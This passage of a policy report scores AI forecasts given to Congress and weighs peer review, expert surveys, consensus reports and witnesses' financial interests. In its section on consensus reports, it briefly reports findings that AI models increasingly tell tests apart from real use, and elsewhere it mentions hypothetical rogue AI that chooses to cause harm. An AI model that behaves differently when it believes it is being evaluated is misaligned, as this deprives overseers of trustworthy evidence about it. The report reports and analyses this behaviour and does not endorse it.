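Amodei gave senators actual growth rates. In his written testimony of July 2023, Amodei said that the "power or intelligence" of an AI system could be measured roughly by multiplying three things. They were the number of chips used to train it, which was growing 2 to 5 times a year, the speed of those chips, which was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms, which was doubling every year. He did not do the multiplication. A speed that doubles every two years grows by √2 a year, so the slowest and fastest versions of his figures are

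$$2 \times \sqrt{2} \times 2 \approx 5.7 \quad \text{and} \quad 5 \times 2 \times 2 = 20$$

times a year. This is a wide range. Over three years the slower rate multiplies the total by about 180, and the faster one by 8,000.

Epoch AI combines the number and speed of chips into one measure, training compute, which is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

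Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about 3 times a year, and Amodei himself guessed about 4 in 2025.

| Input | Amodei's testimony, 2023 | Later estimates |
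|---|---|---|
| Number and speed of chips | 2.8 to 10 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Algorithms | 2 times a year | 2.8 to 4 times a year |
| All together | 5.7 to 20 times a year | 14 to 20 times a year |

Amodei's range contains the later figure, so his claim held up, although he underestimated algorithms. He also left out longer training runs, to which Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If the same share applies to the fivefold annual growth, more and faster chips increased compute only about 2.9-fold a year, which is at the very bottom of his range. So his total was right partly because longer runs made up for slower growth from chips.

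The omission matters because developers cannot keep lengthening training runs indefinitely. Epoch AI warns that when runs stop getting longer, growth in compute could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. Amodei also told senators that the factors behind progress were "not likely to slow down anytime soon". That has been true of training compute so far, and Epoch AI expects its growth trend to continue to 2030.

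But growth in the supply of chips has slowed. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Training runs cannot keep growing 5 times a year if the supply of chips grows only 2.5 times a year, because they would eventually need every available chip. A witness who extends Amodei's trend line in 2027 should be ready to explain where the chips will come from.

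Amodei's formula is weaker as a measure of intelligence, because the inputs grew about as fast as he said but did not predict when ability would jump. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. Leading scores rose by about 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length, and by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Training compute grew fivefold a year both before and after that change. Epoch AI also found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, because the company put more effort into improving a smaller model after its initial training.

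A committee could easily confuse these estimates of progress in algorithms with a much higher one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match an existing level of ability by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, if a company spent $100 million on the compute for a new capability, a rival could match it a year later for about $2 million to $6 million, even if compute itself got no cheaper. Legislators deciding how long they can keep a dangerous capability in a few hands would need this figure more than the growth rate at the frontier. The estimate depends on fitting lines through models' scores on one index, and its author calls the analysis intuitive.

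Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to train the most advanced models, because of the resources required. That forecast has held up, though it was fairly safe and had no deadline. Epoch AI finds that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, and in December 2026 the strongest public models came from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

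Amodei drew a bolder conclusion from his growth rates, writing that in two to three years AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across much of science and engineering. In mathematics he was right, and nearly on time. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), looks at the 100 open problems that mathematicians mention most often in papers and counts 32 that were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results from AI. The previous record for a whole year was four. Amodei's three years had ended in July, early in that wave. Mathematics is only part of his forecast, and the rest is harder to judge because he never defined "extraordinary".

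### How far away is human-level AI?

Witnesses have given Congress and the White House very different dates for human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Much depends on how they worded them:

| Who, when and where | The forecast | When it could be shown wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, Senate, May 2023 | "maybe let's say it's 50 years" | When it arrives, if that is well before 2073 |
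| Bengio, Senate, July 2023 | "within a few years or decades" | Not before the 2040s |
| William Saunders, Senate, September 2024 | Plausible in "as little as three years" | Never, because of "plausible" |
| Anthropic, submission to the White House, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| Jack Clark, House, June 2025 | Truly transformative AI by the end of 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

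Marcus gave his figure of fifty years in passing, while making a point about jobs. He was more careful about AI that improves itself, which he said could come in 2 years or in 20. After the results of 2026, fifty years looks much too long, but it has not yet been proved wrong. AI can now prove famous theorems but still gets basic facts about voting wrong, and Marcus could fairly say that AGI has to handle both well.

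Bengio told senators that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but had recently shortened their estimates to "a few years or decades". The change was worth knowing about, but the new range fits almost any outcome, so it gives lawmakers little help in deciding when a law needs to be ready. Bengio said the short end, "say, 5 years", worried him most because it left too little time to prepare.

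Blumenthal then summed up the panel's view of superhuman AI by saying "we're not decades away" and "perhaps just a couple of years away", and said he thought all three witnesses agreed. Bengio corrected this in his next answer, saying that it could take a few years or a couple of decades because research is "impossible to predict". July 2025 passed without AI of the kind Blumenthal described, which could decide on its own to create a pandemic virus or poison a city's water. Anyone who remembered Blumenthal's summary but missed Bengio's correction might have thought the scientists had raised a false alarm.

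In the same answer, Bengio said that, by his calculations, the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He did not explain the calculations, and nobody asked him to. The claim has the same weakness as the extinction estimates that a judge later kept out of the Musk trial, although those were borrowed and this number was Bengio's own. The prediction cannot be checked because it depends on governments adopting rules they have not adopted.

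Saunders had been a researcher at OpenAI and resigned because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions about AGI. He told senators that one reason for his forecast was OpenAI's new o1 model, which had just gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to earning a gold-medal score. He had trained for the same competition as a teenager. The result is real and can be checked, but a programming contest is a narrow test, and inferring AGI from it leaves the kind of analytical gap that worried the Supreme Court in *Joiner*. The three years in his forecast end in September 2027.

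Anthropic's submission was the most useful of the five because it described powerful AI as a set of abilities that a committee can check one at a time. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use any software that a person doing digital work can, work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.

AI has come closest to the Nobel standard in mathematics. The evidence on long independent work is mixed. METR's longest time horizon for a public model is up to 27 hours, but that still means failing half the time on tasks of that length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An employee who finished fewer than half of their half-day assignments would not be considered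 highly capable. In an early step toward physical work, a laboratory robot has assembled DNA by following a model's instructions. With a few months left, Anthropic's forecast looks likely to come true on time in some fields and late in others.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House committee on competition with China that he expected AI to be truly transformative by the end of 2026, about eighteen months after he testified. He set a shorter deadline than Anthropic's document did, and a much vaguer standard. If a committee took "transformative" to mean everything on Anthropic's list, his forecast would probably miss its deadline. It would count as early if the rest of the list arrived by the middle of 2028.

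### Code and jobs

Two of the most widely repeated predictions about AI and work were never testimony. In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. In May 2025, he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Lawmakers heard about both predictions, but Amodei was not under oath and no committee member could question him at the time.

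The prediction about code was wrong for programmers in general. In late 2026, only a quarter of US businesses used AI at all, according to Census Bureau figures reported by *Fortune*. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, but programmers at the many firms that didn't use AI cannot have handed nearly all their work to it. He was closer to the truth about companies like his own, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers.

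The amount of code AI writes is also a poor guide to how much work gets done. Epoch AI studied contributors to Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The share of working days on which they added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. The increase suggests AI is helping, but on about 92% of days they added no such code.

OpenAI's figures on its research tasks show that AI agents are much better at some tasks than others. The overall success rate doubled between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers models to users, though both tasks are part of the same kind of job. A witness who says that AI "can do the work of an engineer" could cite the monitoring result, but the coding result would count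 against the claim.

These results fit what Altman told senators in 2023 surprisingly well. He said GPT-4 and similar systems were "good at doing tasks, not jobs", which was clearly right about GPT-4, whose time horizon was only a few minutes. But he also said that GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create better ones. That is hard to reconcile with his first statement, and he gave no number, occupation or date. Montgomery's prediction that AI would change "every job" was similarly vague.

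Four of the predictions can't be scored. Marcus thought that new technology might stop creating as many jobs as it destroyed. He also expected AGI to replace a large fraction of human jobs in the long run, but said nobody knew whether that would take 10 years or 100. At the July hearing, Stuart Russell said that "if things go as expected" AI would end up producing most of the economic output of the United States, but he gave no date. Two years later Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that AI would be at least as big as the internet, but he didn't suggest how to measure that.

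Senator Josh Hawley told the May hearing that job losses were not speculative, saying IBM had announced that it was "potentially laying off 7,800 people" because of AI. IBM's chief executive had actually told Bloomberg that AI and automation could replace about 30% of some 26,000 back-office jobs over five years, partly by not filling vacancies. Montgomery, who was representing IBM at the hearing, did not correct Hawley.

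Economic data from late 2026 show little sign so far of mass replacement of workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range for the past two years. If companies had replaced a large share of their office workers and kept producing as much, output per hour should have jumped. Gallup (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

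Workers have done less well by another measure. Their pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income in the same quarter, according to the *International Business Times* (2026), which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This is consistent with the fear that AI will enrich owners at workers' expense, but an investment boom that raises profits could produce the same figure without anyone losing a job. National totals can also hide losses among a small group, such as graduates looking for a first office job, the group Amodei warned about. His forecast runs until May 2030, and testing it will require hiring figures by age and occupation.

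In three years AI went from making up polling places to proving the Riemann hypothesis, yet national productivity hardly changed. A witness who infers job losses from a benchmark score ignores how quickly employers will change the way they work.

### The tally

The overall count covers the claims scored here and in the account of the 2023 warnings that witnesses and companies made to Congress or the White House. It leaves out the senators' own versions of those claims and Amodei's two public predictions about code and jobs. Amodei's forecast about biological weapons counts twice, because it held up for knowledge but has so far failed for laboratory skill.

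| Score | Number | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Held up | 10 | Amodei on what AI could do in biology in 2023, on biological knowledge, on hacking, on growth rates and on science; Bengio on hacking by non-experts; Altman on tasks and on the number of leading developers; Marcus on unreliability; LeCun on reasoning |
| Early or late | 0 | |
| Failed | 2 | Amodei on laboratory skill; Russell on tailored disinformation |
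| Still open | 6 | Marcus on AGI and on self-improving AI; Bengio, Saunders, Anthropic and Clark on human-level or transformative AI |
| Cannot be scored | 11 | Amodei on biological attacks and on autonomous AI; Bengio on viruses that defeat current defences and on cutting the risk of rogue AI; the panel's list of threats to the 2024 election; Altman on accuracy, on jobs and on the internet; Marcus, Montgomery and Russell on jobs or the economy |

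Only 12 of the 29 claims have a result, and 10 of those held up. But another scorer could reasonably judge several of them differently, especially Amodei's on science.

Both failures overstated a danger, and Amodei's failed prediction about code also expected too much too soon. By contrast, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most had underestimated AI. Part of the reason for the difference is that committees worried about AI tend to invite people who expect a lot from it. Another is how sceptics phrase their claims. LeCun described what models lacked in 2023, and Marcus gave a distant date for AGI, so the next three years of progress could not prove either wrong, whereas it could have disproved a prediction of "not before 2030".

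The 10 out of 12 figure is not an error rate, because seven of the ten claims could hardly have failed. Five described how things stood when the witness spoke. The other two, Bengio's on hacking and Altman's on the number of developers, were forecasts without a deadline. If they had not come true yet, they would have been counted as unscorable rather than as failures.

That leaves four forecasts whose dates have passed, and three of them held up. Amodei made all four on a single afternoon, and all depended on the same belief that AI would keep improving at the same pace. Even if they had been independent, three out of four would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The wave of results in mathematics had barely begun when the three years in his science forecast ran out, so a scorer could count that forecast as early, which would cut his record to two out of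 four.

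## What are peer review and expert consensus worth in so fast a field?

Few witnesses have made enough dated forecasts for lawmakers to judge them by, so a committee will also want to know what other experts think of their claims. Two of the Daubert factors, peer review and general acceptance, deal with this. In peer review, other specialists examine the work, usually before a journal publishes it. A method is generally accepted when people in the field rely on it. Both take time, and AI developers now often replace a model within a few months.

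### What peer review shows

The trial judge in the Bendectin case rejected the plaintiffs' reanalyses of earlier studies because no journal had published them. The drug's maker cited more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that it caused malformations. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993) counted publication in a method's favour but did not require it. It noted that publication does not guarantee reliability, and that some claims are "too particular, too new, or of too limited interest" to appear in a journal.

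Reviewers usually read a paper without rerunning the experiment. They are good at noticing that a study lacked a comparison group or that its conclusion goes beyond its data. They are much less likely to catch a bug in the code.

Claims about what one AI model can do are nearly always specific and new. The large machine-learning conferences take about four months to accept or reject a paper, and journals often take longer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a conference paper about the first would still have been under review when the second came out. About two months before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested how well chatbots could persuade American voters, and *Nature* published the results in December 2025. Until early 2026, the length of task that AI could complete was doubling roughly every five to seven months. At that rate,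 it grows four- to eightfold in fifteen months, the time between the voter study and its publication.

The delay in peer review matters less for findings that do not depend on a particular model. A good paper on how to run an uplift study, or on whether a benchmark measures reasoning, will stay useful for years. A committee can reasonably ask a witness to use test methods that have passed peer review, even if nobody has reviewed her latest results.

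Those results mostly appear elsewhere, in system cards that developers publish when they release a model, in preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed yet), and in reports that evaluators such as METR put on their own websites. Early in 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania posted a preprint arguing that METR's trend in time horizons was about to level off. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day that continued the trend, which "effectively" debunked the paper. Two models can't settle whether a trend will level off, but time horizons kept growing, with no plateau by November. A journal would have published the prediction months after the evidence against it. The preprint came out sooner, but a committee aide could find it and miss the later results.

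### Substitutes for peer review

Several other checks are fast enough to be useful, and they catch different mistakes:

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication by outsiders | Lucky runs, mistakes in the analysis, results that depend on one team's setup | Flaws in a test that both teams use |
| Independent evaluation | Half-hearted testing, selective reporting, conclusions that the results don't support | Anything the evaluator lacks the access or time to try |
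| Computer-checked proof | Any false step in a mathematical argument | A formal statement that differs from the problem people care about |
| Publication of test data | Wrong answer keys, unclear questions, unfair scoring | High scores from models that have already seen the questions |

Outsiders who cannot run the same version of a model can still reanalyse the published data, as ErnestScribbler did with METR's time horizons. Reanalysis can expose mistakes in the calculations, but not in how the testers collected the data.

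An independent evaluator can be useful even without running new tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from its models automating research was therefore very low. But most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Even if all 16 had said the model could not do the job, as many as one in six of their colleagues might plausibly have disagreed.

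People are also unreliable judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR (2026) survey, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier findings of a gap between how productive people feel with AI and how productive they are. If people tend to overrate AI's help, Anthropic's 16 employees probably overrated the model too, which makes the company's conclusion slightly more reassuring.

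Mathematicians have the strongest substitute for peer review. They can write a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean then checks every step against the rules of logic. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all of it. Hales and his colleagues finished a computer-checked version in 2014.

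A proof checker applies the same rules to an AI's proof as to a person's. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and the check doesn't show how much people helped. A senator who hears that AI has proved a theorem, and that a program has checked the proof, can be confident about the theorem but should still ask how much of the work the AI did.

Publishing test materials lets outside readers find mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). After the institute posted *Introducing LEAP* on an online forum, readers noticed that it had misreported the results of one question, which the panel itself would later have to settle by vote. The institute corrected both the post and the report, and a critic published a detailed explanation of the error. A journal's reviewers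 might have caught it too, but probably not as quickly.

Developers may train models on published test questions, deliberately or not. This could explain why Opus 4.6's time horizon was shorter when the publicly available tasks were excluded. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing a sample of the questions and letting an outside body inspect the rest.

### Whose agreement counts?

Under the older *Frye* rule, a judge could essentially "count heads" in the relevant field, as the National Academies put it. The result then depends on which experts the judge counts. Polygraph examiners, for example, tend to think better of the polygraph than research psychologists do. In *Daubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not require majority support for a method. It allowed judges to identify a relevant community but did not require it, and said they could be sceptical of a known method with very little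 support. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, that court asked that an expert's method be practised by at least "a recognized minority" of scientists.

The Supreme Court also told judges to look at methods, not conclusions, and this distinction is useful for AI. Researchers broadly accept randomised trials as a way to measure how much AI helps people, even when they argue about the results. They have no accepted method for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Surveys that ask experts for a date therefore measure agreement about a conclusion, which is weaker than agreement about a method.

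Anthropic's surveys show how much the choice of community matters. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of US adults and Anthropic's staff to mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel in August 2026 and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department and did not weight their answers.

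Staff and the public had similar views of what AI could already do. But 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while employed members of the public said 28% of theirs.

Neither group is well placed to judge. The staff use the newest models every day, but they all work for one company and may have joined it because they expected a lot from AI. The public's percentages exclude the 12–21% who answered "don't know" to a given question, an option staff did not have. Opinions also seem unsettled, since the public's 39% had risen to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September.

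LEAP tries to assemble a fairer community. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a selected group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. But "AI expert" is a broad label. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks. That mixture is sensible for forecasting how AI will affect the economy but poorly suited to judging whether a particular model can write attack code.

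The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the panel's best-known forecast. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Under the institute's demanding definition of AGI, one commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

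The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI happens at all, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, which makes about a 40% chance by 2050. News reports could easily and wrongly shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The earlier dates matter more to a legislator. The experts gave a 25% chance that AGI comes by 2039 if it comes at all, or about 20% overall. These figures are approximate because medians for different questions do not combine exactly.

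Researchers have asked similar questions for a decade, and the answers have changed. The first three medians below come from the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran those surveys, also asked about jobs in their 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered.

| Survey | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, published 2018 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
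| AI researchers, 2022 | The same | 2059 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for two milestones that sound almost the same, so legislators should distrust any comparison between surveys that used different wording. LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, which should make it easier to reach than the milestone dated 2047 in the 2023 survey, yet LEAP's date is later. The later date does not show that AI researchers became more cautious after 2023, because LEAP's panel also includes economists and think-tank staff, and its question required most of the panel to agree that AGI exists.

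### Extrapolators and empiricists

Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust a trend. Extrapolators expect a steady trend to continue and want to prepare for where it leads. Empiricists want to see an effect, such as higher productivity or lost jobs, before they accept it. The Foundation for American Innovation sides with the extrapolators and compares their opponents to people who ignore a tsunami forecast because they think they will be safe in a high-rise.

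In Anthropic's surveys, Sacher and colleagues found that staff and the public differed mainly over how capable AI would become and how much time it would save. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If these findings are right, better evidence about capabilities would settle more of the disagreement than better economic theory.

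The evidence so far on capabilities favours those who extrapolate from current trends. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. AI did win gold by then. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and subject experts 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

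The rule did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Although the forecasters underestimated some technologies, they overestimated direct air capture, which they expected to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. It removed 0.01 million. So a committee cannot assume that progress will always be faster than experts predict.

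Empiricists have a better record on effects such as productivity growth, which has hardly changed so far. The trend in test scores is a much safer guide to next year's scores than to next year's unemployment.

Even a forecaster committed to extrapolating trends can change his dates quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI advanced enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. His median moved by more than a year in about three months, so a law that depended on either date would be fragile.

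### When experts are wrong together

Averaging many forecasts cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that everyone shares. Suppose that n experts are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Their average is then as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

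independent experts. If ρ were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, a panel of 339 would be worth about three independent experts. Adding another thousand people would barely help.

The tournament's median forecast was considerably more accurate than the participants were individually, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Both groups erred in the same direction on AI, and Benjamin Todd more recently found the same among most forecasters.

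LEAP may have the same problem. In spring 2026 its experts expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues, the experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That had happened by November 2026, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

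When a panel keeps revising its dates in the same direction, lawmakers can reasonably guess that the next revision will go that way too. This is a reason to think 2050 is more likely too late than too early, though a milestone covering every office job could still take much longer than the trend in test scores suggests.

Lawmakers should not pick out the most accurate forecasters and adopt their views on extinction. In its forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much risk they saw by 2100.

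### How experts write a consensus report

A consensus report gives lawmakers an account of the evidence that people with different views have debated. More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, and a team of over 30 wrote it under Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues say the writers considered the comments but had full discretion over the text.

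The contributors disagree about a lot. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell, who has warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can meaningfully estimate the risk from AGI. The writing group included Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who have argued for different standards of evidence in AI policy. A statement they could all work on together is probably hard to dispute. But the process was not a vote, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it.

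In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and write an annual summary of the science without prescribing policy. Partly to complement that panel, Bengio's team narrowed its 2026 report to risks at the frontier and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. A legislator working on those subjects needs the UN panel's summaries or the 2025 edition of Bengio's report.

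Critics can fairly say that such reports are too slow. Planning for the 2026 report began in February 2025, a year before publication. According to the report, AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. If "reliably" means METR's 80% success rate, as seems likely, agents could complete tasks six times as long by 8 May.

The reports can also be too cautious to help with planning. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that by 2030 progress would slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, which covers nearly every possibility. Bengio's 2023 testimony gave a similarly wide range, "a few years or decades." The reports also make no policy recommendations.

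The most useful findings in these reports go out of date more slowly than the numbers. The warning that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use was correct in February, and the UK AI Security Institute's December findings gave more reason for concern. The wide range for 2030 also accurately describes a divided field, and a narrower one would have required some contributors to concede.

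Experts can work faster when the job is smaller. Governor Newsom requested the California report in September 2024. Bommasani and colleagues circulated a draft for comment the following March and published the final version in June, with a summary of the feedback and their changes. Nine months is still longer than most frontier models stay at the frontier. Lawmakers can use a consensus report to learn which questions experts consider settled, then get current figures from METR or the AI Security Institute.

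### Open letters

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was much quicker to produce than a consensus report and drew far more attention. But it gave no probability, date or reasoning, and the signers may have had quite different dangers in mind.

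The number of signatures on a letter also doesn't show what share of a field agrees with it. People who disagree don't sign, so five hundred names could represent most of the field or a small part of it. Survey researchers at least know how many people they asked. A letter can show that a concern has serious supporters, which is roughly what the Ninth Circuit meant by a recognised minority.

Amodei, Bengio and Russell had all signed the statement by the time they testified together in July 2023, so a senator who treated it as support for their testimony would have counted their opinions twice.

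## How should a witness's money, employer and secret evidence be weighed?

Amodei, Bengio and Russell signed the same warning about extinction, but Amodei ran a company that sold AI models, while Bengio and Russell were university professors. To give Amodei's view less weight than the professors' because of his financial interest, lawmakers would need to know which way that interest biases him, and for the head of an AI company that is surprisingly hard to tell.

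### Interests push in both directions

A developer that describes its models as astonishingly capable may attract investors. Describing them as dangerous may lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and describing them as safe may lead to no rules.

A company's position on regulation can change over time. In 2023 Altman told the Senate in writing that developers should "adhere to an appropriate set of safety requirements", including outside testing, and Warren and Trahan later quoted this in a letter to him. In 2025, while California was negotiating SB 53, its law on frontier AI, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom's office about the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a three-person nonprofit that worked on the law, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was trying to weaken it. Encode was not neutral either, since it had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit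 against OpenAI.

| Witness | May gain if lawmakers think AI is very capable or dangerous | May gain if they think it is limited or safe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Investment, customers, rules that burden rivals | Fewer rules, less liability |
| Chip maker | Bigger orders | Freedom to export |
| Academic | Grants, invitations to testify | Company funding, consulting work, shares in a start-up |
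| Campaigner | Donations to groups that want regulation | Donations to groups that oppose it |
| Well-known sceptic | Little | Books and talks that depend on staying sceptical |
| Former employee | Attention, vindication for leaving | The value of any shares they kept |

Bengio told Senator Klobuchar that many academics have no commercial ties and have a reputation to protect, which made them "a very good yardstick". Their reputation is a real safeguard, but fewer academics lack commercial ties than he implied. Abdalla and Abdalla, whom Casper and colleagues cite, found in 2020 that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

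Disclosure doesn't always help. The 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had five authors with undisclosed industry ties. That October, it gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them, so readers couldn't tell from it who had a conflict.

### Should motive count at all?

There is a reasonable case for ignoring witnesses' motives and looking only at their records. A financial interest does not make a claim false, and the people with the most at stake in a product often know it best. Lawmakers can also check whether a witness's predictions came true, which is easier than judging motives they cannot observe. If money has distorted a witness's judgement, the record should already show it, so marking the witness down for the money as well would count the distortion twice.

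In Todd's review of AI forecasts, company leaders were more accurate than the general public and superforecasters, who mostly had nothing to gain. A legislator who had discounted every forecast in proportion to the forecaster's financial interest would have relied on some of the least accurate ones.

The argument is persuasive for people with long records, but few witnesses have one. Only four of the forecasts scored above had deadlines that have passed, and Amodei made all four. A record also covers only what a witness chose to say. A company's interests can affect which tests it runs and which results it publishes, and a company that published only true and flattering results would have a perfect record. A witness may also answer accurately for years when little is at stake, then slant an answer when a lot is.

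Lawmakers can rely more on a witness's record when deciding how much weight a forecast deserves, and more on the witness's interests when deciding what to ask, because those interests suggest what the witness would prefer to leave out.

### Hawley's questions to Amodei

Hawley's exchange with Amodei in July 2023 shows that a senator can learn a lot about a witness's interests in a few minutes, but that such questions can easily fail to test the testimony itself. When Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, Amodei said that Google controlled no board seats. He did not remember the size of the stake and guessed "low double digits", then accepted the press figures that Hawley read out. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, he also volunteered that the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing. So Google was Anthropic's supplier as well as its part-owner,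 which the press figures alone would not have shown.

Hawley then asked whether there were plans to build Claude into Google's search engine. Amodei said this was not happening "at the present time". Hawley pointed out that he had asked about plans, and Amodei replied that he could not speak to the future. Hawley spent most of his remaining time on what combining the two might do to consumers.

Hawley never asked how any of this affected Amodei's evidence. Google's stake in Anthropic gives little reason to doubt Amodei's warning about biological weapons. Anthropic's own position mattered more, because Amodei was recommending compulsory testing and auditing of powerful new models. A company that already tested its models extensively might spend less than its rivals to comply with such a rule. Hawley could have asked what the rule would cost Anthropic and its competitors, and whether Amodei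 would still support it if it delayed the next Claude by six months.

### Statements against interest

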